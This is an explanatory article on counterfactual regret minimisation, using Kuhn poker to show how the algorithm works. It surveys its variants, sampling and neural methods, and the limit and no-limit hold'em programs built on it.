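# Which hidden-information games suit counterfactual regret minimisation

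## What does it mean to solve a game with hidden information?

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is an algorithm for working out how to play games in which each player knows something the others do not. A program running CFR plays against itself many times, and at every decision point it shifts towards the actions that would have done better. The gain it missed by not taking those actions is called regret. Programs built on CFR have beaten professionals at two-player poker. Auctions, negotiations and many other card and board games also involve hidden information, and how well CFR suits them depends on what it computes. In two-player poker, it approximates a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Goykhman (2018) notes in *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker* that solving such a game usually means finding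 a Nash equilibrium.

In chess, both players see the whole board, so a player can judge a position by looking only at what may follow from it. A poker player cannot, because whether to call a bet with a middling hand depends on how often the opponent would make the same bet with a worse one. The decision therefore depends on how the opponent plays hands they may not be holding. A solution has to cover every hand at once, and it usually consists of probabilities rather than single best moves.

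### The game tree

Harold Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), cut poker down to three cards and one bet, making it small enough to solve by hand. Each player puts one chip into the pot (the ante) and takes one card from a pack of Jack, Queen and King. The third card stays face down. The first player either checks (passes without betting) or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player either folds and loses the ante or calls by matching the chip. If the second player calls, the player with the higher card wins two chips from the other. After a check, the second player can also check or can bet one chip. If both check, the player with the higher card wins one chip. If the second player bets, the first player must fold or call, because raising isn't allowed.

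Game theorists draw a game like this as a tree. At each branching point one player acts, each branch is an action, and each end point has a payoff. The shuffle is also a move, made by a fictitious player called chance, who picks one of the six possible deals, each with probability 1/6. The betting can then go five ways, so Kuhn poker has thirty possible plays.

The game tree alone doesn't show what each player knows. A first player with the Queen can't tell whether the opponent has the Jack or the King, and so has to act the same way in both cases. An information set is a group of situations that the player whose turn it is cannot tell apart. In the lecture notes *Foundations of extensive-form games*, Farina (2024) counts twelve information sets in Kuhn poker. For each of the three cards, the first player has an opening decision and, if the opponent bets after a check, a later one; the second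 player has one decision after a check and another after a bet. A strategy gives the probability of each action at each of a player's information sets.

Describing play one information set at a time is safe only under perfect recall, which means that no player forgets earlier actions or anything once learned. A player who checked a Queen and then forgot the card would violate this condition. Kuhn proved in 1953 that, with perfect recall, separate probabilities at each information set can achieve everything that a random choice among complete plans can. This greatly simplifies even Kuhn poker, where the first player has 27 complete plans and the second has 64. The first player's optimal mixtures of plans form a five-dimensional set, but Kuhn needed only one free number to describe them as probabilities at each decision. CFR relies on the same result because it also works on one information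 set at a time. Farina warns that solving a game can become intractable without perfect recall.

### Why the Jack has to bluff

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given fixed strategy of the other players. In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. Kuhn poker has infinitely many equilibria, one for each value of a number α between 0 and 1/3:

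| Card | First player opens | First player, facing a bet after checking | Second player, after a check | Second player, facing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bets with probability α | folds | bets with probability 1/3 | folds |
| Queen | checks | calls with probability α + 1/3 | checks | calls with probability 1/3 |
| King | bets with probability 3α | calls | bets | calls |

A bet with the Jack is a bluff, since the Jack can never win a showdown. The ratio of one bluff to three bets with the King comes from the position of an opponent who holds the Queen. Folding costs that opponent one chip. Calling wins two chips from a Jack and loses two to a King. Before the bet the two cards are equally likely, so if the first player bets the Jack with probability *b* and the King with probability *k*, a call earns on average

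2(*b* − *k*) / (*b* + *k*),

which equals −1, the cost of folding, exactly when *k* = 3*b*.

If the first player bluffs less than that, the second player should always fold the Queen. But then betting the Jack loses half a chip on average, while checking it loses a whole chip, so the first player should bluff more. If the first player bluffs too much, the second player should always call with the Queen, and every bluff loses two chips. Play is stable only when calling and folding with the Queen earn the same on average. The calling rate with the Queen follows in the same way. If the second player calls with probability *c*, a bluff with the Jack earns 1 − 3*c* on average against the Queen and −2 against the King. The average of the two equals the −1 from checking when *c* = 1/3.

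At α = 0 the first player never bluffs, but must then also never open with a bet on the King. The second player can't avoid bluffing this way. After a check, betting the King can only help, so *k* is 1 and the second player must bluff with the Jack exactly one time in three in every equilibrium.

Kuhn showed that a player can calculate how often to bluff from the sizes of the ante and the bet, without knowing anything about the opponent's psychology. He was answering the common view that bluffing is a matter of psychology and so puts poker beyond mathematics. If the ante is *a* and the bet is *b*, the second player should bluff the Jack with probability *b*/(2*a* + *b*). That is one time in five when the bet is half the ante, one in three when they are equal, and three in seven when the bet is one and a half antes. When the bet is two antes or more, there is an equilibrium with no bluffing,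 because the risk of running into a King is too large for the pot.

The first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. This is easy to verify for α = 0, where the first player always starts with a check. With the Jack, the first player loses one chip against either card. With the Queen, they win an average of 2/3 of a chip against the Jack and lose an average of 4/3 against the King. With the King, they win one chip against the Queen and an average of 4/3 against the Jack, because the second player sometimes bluffs with the Jack. These six results add up to −1/3, and the six deals are equally likely, so the average is −1/18. The average loss is the same for every other α. Kuhn attributed it to having to act first. *The Curvature Shadow* (2026) checked the whole family by computer at 40 values of α and found that neither player could gain by deviating at any of them, up to rounding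 error in the sixteenth decimal place.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

Kuhn poker is zero-sum, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give the players the same average result, called the value of the game, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least that value on average against any opponent. If the first player follows an equilibrium strategy, the second player's equilibrium strategy is a best response to it. No other reply earns the second player more on average, so the first player does no worse against any other reply. The guarantee holds even if the first player announces the strategy in advance, including its probabilities. Over many hands, with the players swapping seats, an equilibrium player at worst breaks even on average.

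The first player's strategy from one equilibrium and the second player's strategy from another also form an equilibrium. The first player's strategy guarantees at least the value of the game, and the second player's concedes at most that value, so the expected payoff is exactly the value and neither player can gain by deviating. The first player in Kuhn poker can therefore pick any α without knowing which equilibrium the opponent has chosen.

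Both arguments fail in general-sum games, where the players can gain or lose together, and in games with three or more players. In these games, an opponent's mistake can hurt a player who made none, and two players who follow different equilibria can both do badly.

In large games, programs only get close to an equilibrium. Exploitability measures how close a strategy is by how much more than the game's value a best-responding opponent wins against it, which is zero at equilibrium. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, used it to decide when an approximation is good enough. They imagined someone playing a perfect best response for 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years. If a strategy loses less than a thousandth of a big blind (the standard unit of stakes) per hand, even that lifetime of play could not show with 95% confidence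 that the strategy was imperfect. Their program Cepheus reached 0.986 thousandths in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, so they called the game "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means that their strategy secures the value from the start of the game, but does not give a best reply to every position that could come up.

### What it does not promise

An equilibrium strategy need not win much from a weak player. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, calculated exactly what equilibrium play in Kuhn poker earns against several bad opponents, and what a best response would earn. The figures are chips per hand, averaged over both seats:

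| Opponent | Equilibrium play | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Folder: never bets or calls, even with the King | 0.144 | 1.000 |
| Calling station: calls far too often | 0.096 | 0.375 |
| Maniac: bets every Jack, calls with every Queen | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| Nit: bets and calls only with the King | 0.000 | 0.250 |

The two zeros belong to the maniac and the nit, who play in opposite ways and both play badly. Their only errors are bluffing the Jack or calling with the Queen at the wrong rate. Against equilibrium play, both options in those decisions have the same expected value, so getting the rate wrong loses nothing. The folder, by contrast, folds Kings, which is a mistake against any opponent.

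The choice of equilibrium also matters here, though all are equally safe. Against the folder, the seat-averaged winnings range from 0.111 at α = 0 to 0.222 at α = 1/3. (The 0.144 in the table fits α = 0.1, not the 1/3 that the paper gives.) CFR does not specifically search for the most profitable equilibrium. Goykhman tried it on an older model of poker by John von Neumann, in which the players receive random numbers instead of cards and the second player has many equilibrium strategies. CFR reached one of them at random, while a genetic algorithm, which improves strategies by repeated selection, typically found the one that profits most from the first player's errors.

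The gap persists in real poker. Bowling and colleagues ran matches between Cepheus and a series of older programs. Hyperborean 2009, a competition entry from the University of Alberta, lost 18.9 thousandths of a big blind per hand to Cepheus, but a best response would have won 440.8 from it. Its 2008 predecessor lost slightly more to Cepheus, 22.5, but would have lost only 266.8 to a best response. A match against a near-perfect opponent is therefore a poor test of how exploitable a program is, and the two measures can rank programs in opposite orders. People make outright mistakes in a game this size, and Cepheus profits from them without targeting them. It won 87 thousandths per hand from the best fifth of the regular visitors to its website. A common benchmark for a professional against a weaker player is 50.

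Playing the best response instead of an equilibrium strategy requires knowing the opponent's strategy. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) calls the equilibrium a "pessimistic" solution, but also points out that a match against a human lasts a few hundred hands at most, so a program has to learn the opponent's weaknesses fast. A player who leaves equilibrium to punish a weakness also becomes exploitable, because a skilled opponent can fake the weakness and then punish the response to it. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) raises this danger as an objection to programs that rely on exploitation alone.

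### Three questions to ask of any game

A game can be too large to solve with the available memory and time, though better algorithms and more hardware can raise that limit. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has 288, but it has more than 10⁸⁶ complete plans without randomisation, too many for any method that lists them. Two-player limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets. In 1997 the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker. Bowling and colleagues announced their solution to two-player limit hold'em in 2015.

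In principle, an algorithm can compute an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game tree. For general-sum games and games with three or more players, the problem is PPAD-complete, and Ganzfried and colleagues note that most researchers believe no efficient algorithm for it exists. More hardware helps much less with these games because the work may grow exponentially with the size of the game.

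Whether equilibrium play is desirable depends on the game and the opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game against a stranger who may be an expert, the guarantee it provides is hard to improve on. Against a known maniac in Kuhn poker, the same strategy earns nothing, even though the game is tiny and its solution was published in 1950. When players have interests in common, how well an equilibrium strategy does depends on whether the other side is willing to play the matching one.

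## How does counterfactual regret minimisation work?

CFR solves a game by splitting it into one small problem for each information set. At each one, a simple rule turns the regrets recorded there into action probabilities. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues proved in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007) that keeping regret low at each information set separately also keeps it low for the whole game. They used the method to solve simplified versions of limit hold'em with up to 10¹² game states, a hundred times as many as earlier methods could handle.

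### Regret matching

The rule at each information set is usually regret matching, which the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000. Consider a player who faces the same choice over and over. After each round, the player compares what each action would have earned with what their own mixture of actions earned on average. The difference is that action's regret for the round, and the player keeps a running total *R*(*a*) for each action *a*. In the next round, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero:

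σ(*a*) = *R*⁺(*a*) / Σ *R*⁺(*b*)

Here *R*⁺ is the total with negative values replaced by zero, and the sum runs over all available actions *b*. Totals of 6, 2 and −5 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. If no total is positive, every action gets the same probability.

Regret matching keeps the totals small against any opponent, even one who adapts to it. In any round, the regrets average to zero when weighted by the player's probabilities, because each regret is measured against the player's average result. Those probabilities are proportional to the positive totals, so the vector of positive totals is at right angles to the vector of new regrets. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the positive-total vector grows by at most *A*Δ² per round, where *A* is the number of actions and Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. After *T* rounds the length is at most Δ√(*AT*),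 and no single total can exceed it. Regret per round therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T*.

### Counterfactual value

An action at an information set in a larger game has no fixed payoff. What it earns depends on which situation the player is really in and on how everyone plays afterwards. CFR scores it by its counterfactual value:

*v*(*I*, *a*) = Σ π₋ᵢ(*h*) × π(*ha*, *z*) × *u*(*z*)

The sum covers every situation *h* in the information set *I* and every end point *z* that can follow. The first factor, π₋ᵢ(*h*), is the probability that chance and the opponents make the moves leading to *h*. The second is the probability of reaching *z* from *h* if the player takes action *a* and everyone then follows their current strategy. The third is the player's payoff at *z*.

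The first factor leaves out the probabilities of the player's own earlier moves. It treats those moves as certain, as if the player had been trying to reach *I*, which is why the value is called "counterfactual". In Kuhn poker, a first player who always bets the Jack never has to face a bet after checking it. If the player's own probabilities counted, that decision would have zero weight and a bad strategy there would never improve. Checking the Jack might then look worse than it is, only because of the bad play that follows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the weighting is used because it keeps updates going at information sets that the player rarely visits. The opponents' probabilities still count, so an information set that their play rules out gets no update.

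### One update in Kuhn poker

*GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes each iteration of CFR as two passes through the game tree followed by two updates. The first pass goes down from the root, multiplying probabilities to find how likely each situation is. The second goes up from the end points, averaging payoffs to find the counterfactual values. The program then adds the new regrets to the totals. Regret matching turns these totals into the next strategy, and the program adds the current strategy to a running average.

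Suppose both players start by choosing every action with probability 1/2, and the first player holds the Jack. If the first player bets, the opponent folds half the time, and the first player wins one chip. The opponent calls the other half of the time, and the first player loses two. Betting therefore earns −0.5 chips on average. If the first player checks, the opponent checks half the time, and the first player loses one chip. The other half of the time the opponent bets, and the first player either folds for −1 or calls for −2, which averages −1.5. Checking therefore earns −1.25 chips on average.

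Betting and checking equally often earns the player −0.875 on average, so the regrets are +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for checking. CFR multiplies both by 1/3, the probability of being dealt the Jack. Only betting has positive regret, so in the next iteration the first player always bets with the Jack. The same calculation gives the same regrets for the Queen and King, so the first player also always bets with those.

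The second player adjusts at the same time and now calls every bet with a Queen or King. The table shows the Jack over the first three iterations. It omits the factor of 1/3, which is constant and so doesn't affect the strategy.

| Iteration | Probability of betting | Betting earns | Checking earns | Total regret for betting | Total regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
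| 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.375 | −2 | −1 | −0.25 | 1 |

In iteration 4 the Jack never bets. In iteration 2 the first player never checks. Decisions are weighted by the opponents' probabilities, so the second player's decisions after a check have zero weight and don't change.

### From small regrets to an equilibrium

The central theorem of Zinkevich and colleagues is that a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets. Suppose that, in hindsight, the first player should always have checked the Jack and then folded to a bet. Changing only the opening action would have gained at most the regret recorded at that decision. Changing the response to a bet as well would have added at most the regret recorded there, because that regret is already calculated as if the player always checks. In a bigger tree, the same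 argument applies step by step from the last decisions up to the first.

Combining this with the limit for regret matching gives a limit on a player's average regret after *T* iterations:

average regret ≤ Δ × *N* × √*A* / √*T*

*N* is the number of information sets the player has, and *A* is the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving the limit takes four times as many iterations. A game with twice as many information sets also needs four times as many iterations to reach the same limit, and each iteration takes longer.

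The theorem's limit on regret is very loose. In Kuhn poker, where Δ is 4, *N* is 6 and *A* is 2, it would take about 11.5 million iterations to guarantee an average regret of 0.01 chips. For large games, the limit can be useless for predicting actual regret. Zinkevich and colleagues ran two billion iterations on a simplified hold'em with 57 million information sets. For that run, the general formula guarantees only that average regret is at most roughly a thousand times the whole range of payoffs. In fact, a best response within the simplified game could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy, while a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. They also proved a tighter limit for poker that does not depend on how finely the simplified game divides up the cards.

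Low regret leads to an equilibrium because the game is zero-sum. Each player's average regret is what their best fixed strategy would have earned per round, minus what they did earn. Adding the two regrets cancels the actual earnings and leaves the total that best responses could gain against the two players' average strategies. So if each player's average regret is below ε, the average strategies are within 2ε of an equilibrium.

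This argument does not require regret matching. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) states the convergence result for any efficient rule that keeps regret low at each decision point. Most later variants of CFR replace regret matching with a different rule.

### Why the average matters

The proof applies to the average strategy over all iterations, and the latest strategy can be far from equilibrium. In the table, the probability of bluffing with the Jack goes from 50% to 100% to 37.5% and then to zero. In every equilibrium, it is between 0 and 1/3. Once the first player stops bluffing, folding the Queen to a bet does better than calling, so the second player's total regret for folding gradually rises. When the second player folds the Queen often enough, bluffing becomes profitable again.

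Each player responds to regrets accumulated against the opponent's past play, so both tend to overshoot the equilibrium probabilities. Near equilibrium, bluffing with the Jack earns nearly the same as checking it, so nothing keeps the players at those probabilities. Their strategies can keep cycling while the average of those strategies converges.

The average must also allow for how often the player gets to each decision. CFR weights each iteration's strategy at an information set by the probability that the player's own moves lead there:

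average(*I*, *a*) = Σ πᵢ(*I*) σ(*I*, *a*) / Σ πᵢ(*I*)

Both sums run over the iterations. For the first player's decision after checking with the Jack and facing a bet, the weights in the first three iterations are 1/2, 0 and 5/8. The second weight is 0 because the player never checked with the Jack in that iteration. CFR therefore weights regrets by the opponents' probabilities and the average strategy by the player's own.

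### Faster update rules

CFR+ is a variant of CFR that Tammelin (2014) introduced in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*. It resets any negative regret total to zero after each iteration, updates the players in turn instead of simultaneously, and gives later iterations more weight in the average. The reset lets an action recover quickly once it starts to do well. In the table, checking begins the second iteration with a regret total of −0.375. Resetting that to zero would cut the probability of bluffing in the third iteration from 37.5% to 27%.

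In one-card poker, CFR+ reached the same accuracy as ordinary CFR in less than a tenth of the iterations. Theory doesn't explain this speed, because the proven limit on CFR+'s error is twice as loose as the limit for ordinary CFR. Tammelin also found that the current strategy came close to converging by itself, so averaging was often unnecessary. CFR+'s tables contain many zeros, which makes them easier to compress. Bowling and colleagues used CFR+ to compute Cepheus, their near-perfect limit hold'em strategy.

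Updating the players in turn accounts for much of the gain. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, put the speedup at one to two orders of magnitude and call it "largely unexplained". They found that information about the first player's newest strategy has to go into the stored regrets, and that letting the second player see and anticipate that strategy, a common explanation for the speedup, is not enough. In a family of small games, they gave the second player the same information only as a temporary forecast, without adding it to the regret totals, and the result was 5 to 154 times further from equilibrium than with true alternation. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) adds that guarantees for simultaneous self-play do not automatically extend to alternation, which complicates the theory.

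Early mistakes can slow down both CFR and CFR+. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) gives the example of three actions with payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The first iteration gives all three equal probability, and the large loss leaves the other two actions with regrets of 333,333 and 333,334. Later iterations change these regrets by at most one, so CFR+ needs 471,407 iterations to settle on the best action. Weighting each iteration in proportion to its number reduces this to 970.

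Their recommended version, discounted CFR, is less drastic. At iteration *t* it multiplies positive totals by *t*^1.5/(*t*^1.5 + 1) and halves negative ones. It matched or beat CFR+ in every game they tried, usually by a factor of two or three, though the two were about equal in Goofspiel, a bidding card game with few disastrous moves. Some programs save time by temporarily skipping actions with very negative regret. Halving negative totals makes this harder, because bad actions no longer build up such totals.

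Predictive CFR+ adds a forecast of the next regret, usually a copy of the last one, before choosing the strategy. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, describe its update rule as the best on most benchmarks, though other versions do better on poker games. In one game with three actions per player, Predictive CFR+ converges no faster than 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of iterations. They trace the problem to regret vectors that shrink. The shorter the vector, the more one new regret changes the strategy, so play becomes erratic and the opponent's forecasts get worse.

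Their own rule, IREG-PRM+, prevents the vector from shrinking. In simple zero-sum games, its average strategy provably converges at a rate of 1/*T*, and in tests IREG-PRM+ did at least as well as the predictive rule. Their extension to CFR requires an equilibrium in which every action has a positive probability. Kuhn poker has no such equilibrium, since a player should never fold the King to a bet.

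### A rule found by automated search

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used their system, AlphaEvolve, to search for better rules. A language model rewrote the parts of CFR that store regrets, choose the strategy and compute the average, and AlphaEvolve kept the versions with the lowest exploitability on four small games. The best version, VAD-CFR, was then the most accurate method on 15 of 18 games after 1,000 iterations, and in the top three on the rest.

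The researchers removed the original algorithm's features one at a time and found that only three mattered much outside the four training games. The simplified version, WOP-CFR, keeps those three. It leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average, discounts negative regrets quickly, and uses a forecast when choosing the strategy. It came first on 14 of the 18 games and did slightly better than the original on games outside the training set.

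Li and colleagues' treatment of negative regrets is less new than their description suggests. They call it an "almost instantaneous" way of forgetting them, but by their formula the multiplier falls from one half to about one third over 1,000 iterations, while discounted CFR uses one half throughout. The 500-iteration delay is half the test length, so it may not suit longer runs. Li and colleagues give no proof of convergence, report a single run of the search, and tested only games with fewer than 350,000 information sets.

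### Sampling

Ordinary CFR goes through the whole tree in every iteration. Monte Carlo CFR, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2009, visits only a random part of it and uses the results as estimates. The 2007 program already sampled the cards, drawing one deal per iteration and exploring all the betting that could follow. Each iteration then covered 18,496 game states instead of 1.65 × 10¹², and a single processor core ran about 750 iterations a second. After 200 million iterations, the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, yet its strategy was exploitable for less than 13 thousandths of a small bet per hand.

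Sampling only the cards saves less computation when most of the tree consists of players' decisions. Gibson (2014), in *Regret Minimization in Games*, found this method very slow in three-player hold'em. External sampling also draws the opponents' actions at random and tries every action only for the player whose regrets it is updating. Outcome sampling follows only one complete play of the game.

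Following a single play at a time increases the variance of the program's estimates. In the opening iteration of Kuhn poker, for example, betting is worth −0.5 to a first player holding a Jack. The program chooses to bet only half the time, so it has to double the result to get the right average. Its estimates for betting are then +2, −4 or 0 (when it checks). If it bet only once in a hundred plays, they would be +100, −200 or 0. Over a long game, the probabilities of successive choices multiply, and the estimates can swing so widely that the program needs a huge number of plays to average them out.

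Noise also changes which update rules are worth using. Brown and Sandholm report that CFR+'s resets and weighted averages bring no improvement when combined with sampling. Giving later iterations more weight did help in their hold'em tests, especially where players could make very costly mistakes.

### Neural networks in place of tables

A table of regrets needs an entry for every action at every information set, and the entries for one hand can't be used for a similar one. Waugh, Morrill and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation*, replaced the table with a learned function that estimates regret from features such as the strength of a hand. Merging similar hands in advance is a special case in which the function must give the same estimate for every hand in a group. A learned function can also change the groupings during training. Its guarantee is weaker,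 however, because some regret may never disappear if the function's errors don't shrink over time.

Deep CFR, which Noam Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines counterfactual regret minimisation with neural networks and external sampling. One network learns to predict regrets from the sampled parts of the tree, and another learns the average strategy. This removes the need for a table, but adds training time and error from both the sampling and the networks.

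ESCHER, which Stephen McAleer and colleagues introduced in 2022, deals with the variance of following single plays. It trains a network to estimate the value of each full situation, including the cards that the player can't see. The program computes regrets from these estimates, so it doesn't have to divide results by small probabilities. In the Jack example, it would directly estimate the value of betting at about −0.5 instead of averaging numbers like +100 and −200. The quality of the regrets then depends on the network's accuracy.

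### Faster hardware

Graphics processors (GPUs) can now run ordinary CFR much faster when the whole game tree fits in memory. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) rewrote the algorithm as matrix operations and ran it up to 3,413 times as fast as the C++ version in OpenSpiel, a widely used research library. OpenSpiel's designers put readability ahead of speed, which makes the speedup look larger, and well-optimised programs on ordinary processors were still faster than the GPU program.

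In *GPU-CFR*, from September 2026, Li and Huang work out the fixed sequence of operations for a game once and then replay it in every iteration. On the same GPU, this was 30 to 80 times as fast as Kim and Sandholm's program. For a late stage of no-limit hold'em with 83,040 information sets, an iteration takes 0.4 milliseconds, so a thousand take less than half a second.

Neither program makes the tables much smaller. GPU-CFR uses about 570 bytes for each point in the tree, so limit hold'em, with its 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states, would need about 500 million terabytes.

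### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that CFR converges to an equilibrium holds for finite games that meet these conditions:

- There are two players. The limit on each player's regret holds with any number, but the step from low regret to equilibrium does not. Gibson notes that CFR generally fails to find an equilibrium even in small three-player games.
- The game is zero-sum. Otherwise the players' earnings don't cancel, and low regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would have done better with one fixed strategy throughout.
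- Players have perfect recall. All the situations in an information set then follow the same earlier choices by that player, which is what allows CFR to leave the player's own probabilities out of the regrets. Poker programmers often break this condition on purpose by merging hands that a player could once tell apart. Gibson reports that such programs often play better than ones of the same size with perfect recall, even though the original proof doesn't cover them.
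- The program knows the rules. To go through the tree it needs every legal action, every payoff and the probability of every chance event. Sampling versions can make do with a simulator.
- Every information set that matters gets enough updates. A full pass through the tree takes care of this. A sampling program must give every possible play some chance of being drawn, and the rarer a play is, the noisier the estimates become.

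## Which features of poker did the winning programs depend on?

Between 2015 and 2017, three programs used versions of CFR to master two-player Texas hold'em. Cepheus nearly solved the limit game, in which the rules fix the size of every bet. DeepStack and Libratus beat professionals at the no-limit game, in which players choose how much to bet. Brown and Sandholm note that Cepheus used CFR+, DeepStack used a blend of CFR and CFR+, and Libratus used CFR+ for the late part of each game.

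Poker helped these programs in six ways:

- Everything the players do after the deal is public, and only their private cards are hidden.
- A player holds one of just 1,326 possible pairs of cards, so a program can list the probability of each. Poker players call this list a range.
- Hands have an order of strength, so a program can group similar ones.
- A game ends after at most four rounds of betting.
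- The rules determine every payoff and the probability of every deal.
- Researchers can calculate a strategy's exploitability, or at least a lower limit on it, and so can tell whether a new version is better.

Pluribus, a later program, beat professionals at six-player tables, where CFR's guarantee doesn't apply.

### Solving the whole limit game

In hold'em, each player gets two private cards. Three shared cards then appear face up together (the flop), followed by a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river). Players bet before the flop and after each of these steps. If nobody folds, the player who can make the best five-card hand wins.

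No suit outranks another, so many of the limit game's 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets differ only in which suit is which. A program can merge these without losing anything, which leaves 1.38 × 10¹³. Bowling and colleagues calculated that the regrets and strategy for these would fill 262 terabytes uncompressed, and they compressed them to less than 11 terabytes.

Cepheus's developers divided the game into 110,565 parts according to the flop cards and the betting up to the end of the flop round. Both players see these cards and bets, so each information set belongs to only one part, and 199 machines could work on different parts at once. The full run took 1,579 iterations of about an hour each, over 68.5 days, and used 900 core-years of computing. It reduced Cepheus's exploitability to 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per game.

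Measuring that figure required a faster way to compute a best response. The usual method visits every game state, which would take ten years for limit hold'em even at three billion states a second. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) worked through public states instead. A public state is what both players can see, which in poker means the shared cards and the bets so far. For each public state, their program stores the probability that the opponent would reach it with each possible hand. The opponent can't see the other player's cards, so the program can use the same probabilities for all 1,326 hands the other player might hold. They estimated that this made the calculation about 110 times as fast.

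Poker hands are ranked by strength, which saves the program time at the showdown. Comparing every possible hand with every other takes more than a million comparisons. If the program sorts the hands first, it can go through the list once, tracking how much of the opponent's range is weaker and how much is stronger. In practice, this was 7.7 times as fast.

### Merging hands and bets

In the no-limit game that researchers use, each player starts with 200 big blinds and can bet almost any number of chips. The game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so CFR cannot visit them all. According to *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020), the leading approach before 2017 was abstraction, in which a program solved a smaller game where similar situations shared one strategy, then used that strategy in the real game. It might treat a king-high flush like a queen-high one,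 and a bet of $101 like a bet of $100.

Programs built this way were still weaker than the best humans. One of them, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb in 2015. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a test that revealed much larger weaknesses. The test player, local best response, has access to the probabilities in the strategy it is testing, so it can calculate the opponent's exact range after every action. It then chooses the action that would earn the most if neither player bet again. This way of playing is crude but legal, so its winnings are a lower limit on the strategy's exploitability.

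In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) used this test and measured losses of 4,020 mbb for Slumbot and 3,302 mbb for Act1. These programs had come second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, losing only 12 and 17 mbb on average. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb. Lisý and Bowling found that grouping cards caused considerably more of the losses than restricting bet sizes.

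### When a finer abstraction plays worse

Researchers had assumed that a more detailed abstraction would give a better strategy. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues tested this in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (2009), using Leduc hold'em, which is small enough for exact calculation. The deck has two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings. Each player gets one private card, and one shared card follows.

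In one abstraction, neither player could tell a Jack from a Queen, and they learned from the shared card only whether they had a pair. The solution was exploitable for 272.2 thousandths of a bet per hand. When both players could tell all three private cards apart, exploitability rose to 359.9. The choice of equilibrium didn't explain the difference, because even the best equilibrium of the finer game was exploitable for 357.7. Adding bet sizes could also raise exploitability. In a no-limit version, it was 238.0 when the abstraction had only all-in bets and 373.3 when it also had pot-sized bets.

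Adding actions to an abstraction can produce a worse strategy because the solution exploits limits on the opponent that don't exist in the real game. Suppose a player can choose A or B, and the opponent can choose C or D. A earns 8 against C and nothing against D. B earns 5 against C and 6 against D. If the abstraction leaves out both A and D, the player has to choose B and earns at least 5 in the real game. If the abstraction includes A but still leaves out D, the player chooses A to earn 8. A real opponent can respond with D, and the player then earns nothing.

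Waugh and colleagues proved that adding detail to one player's side is harmless if the opponent's side has no abstraction, but a game that detailed is usually too large to solve. Johanson and colleagues measured the exploitability of more than three dozen limit hold'em strategies and found that finer abstractions generally lowered it. One exception was Hyperborean 2009, whose designers had made a finer abstraction feasible by solving it in separate fragments, a method that Bowling and colleagues call unsound.

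### Why a position has no value of its own

A chess program can look a few moves ahead and then estimate the value of the position it reaches. This doesn't work in poker, because the value of a position depends on both players' ranges, as with the Queen's decision in Kuhn poker.

The ranges depend on how the players acted earlier, and that depends on what they could have earned elsewhere in the game. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a game called Coin Toss. Only the coin's owner sees how a fair toss lands. The owner can sell the coin, which earns 50 cents if it is Heads and costs 50 cents if it is Tails. Otherwise a second player guesses the result. The owner pays a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong.

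A guesser who always says Heads loses an average of 75 cents, because the owner sells Heads and plays Tails. One who always says Tails loses an average of 25 cents. The best strategy is to say Heads 25% of the time. The owner then earns 50 cents with Heads and loses 50 cents with Tails, whether playing or selling, and breaks even on average. If the selling prices for Heads and Tails were swapped, the guesser would have to say Heads 75% of the time, even though the rules and payoffs of the guessing part of the game would be the same.

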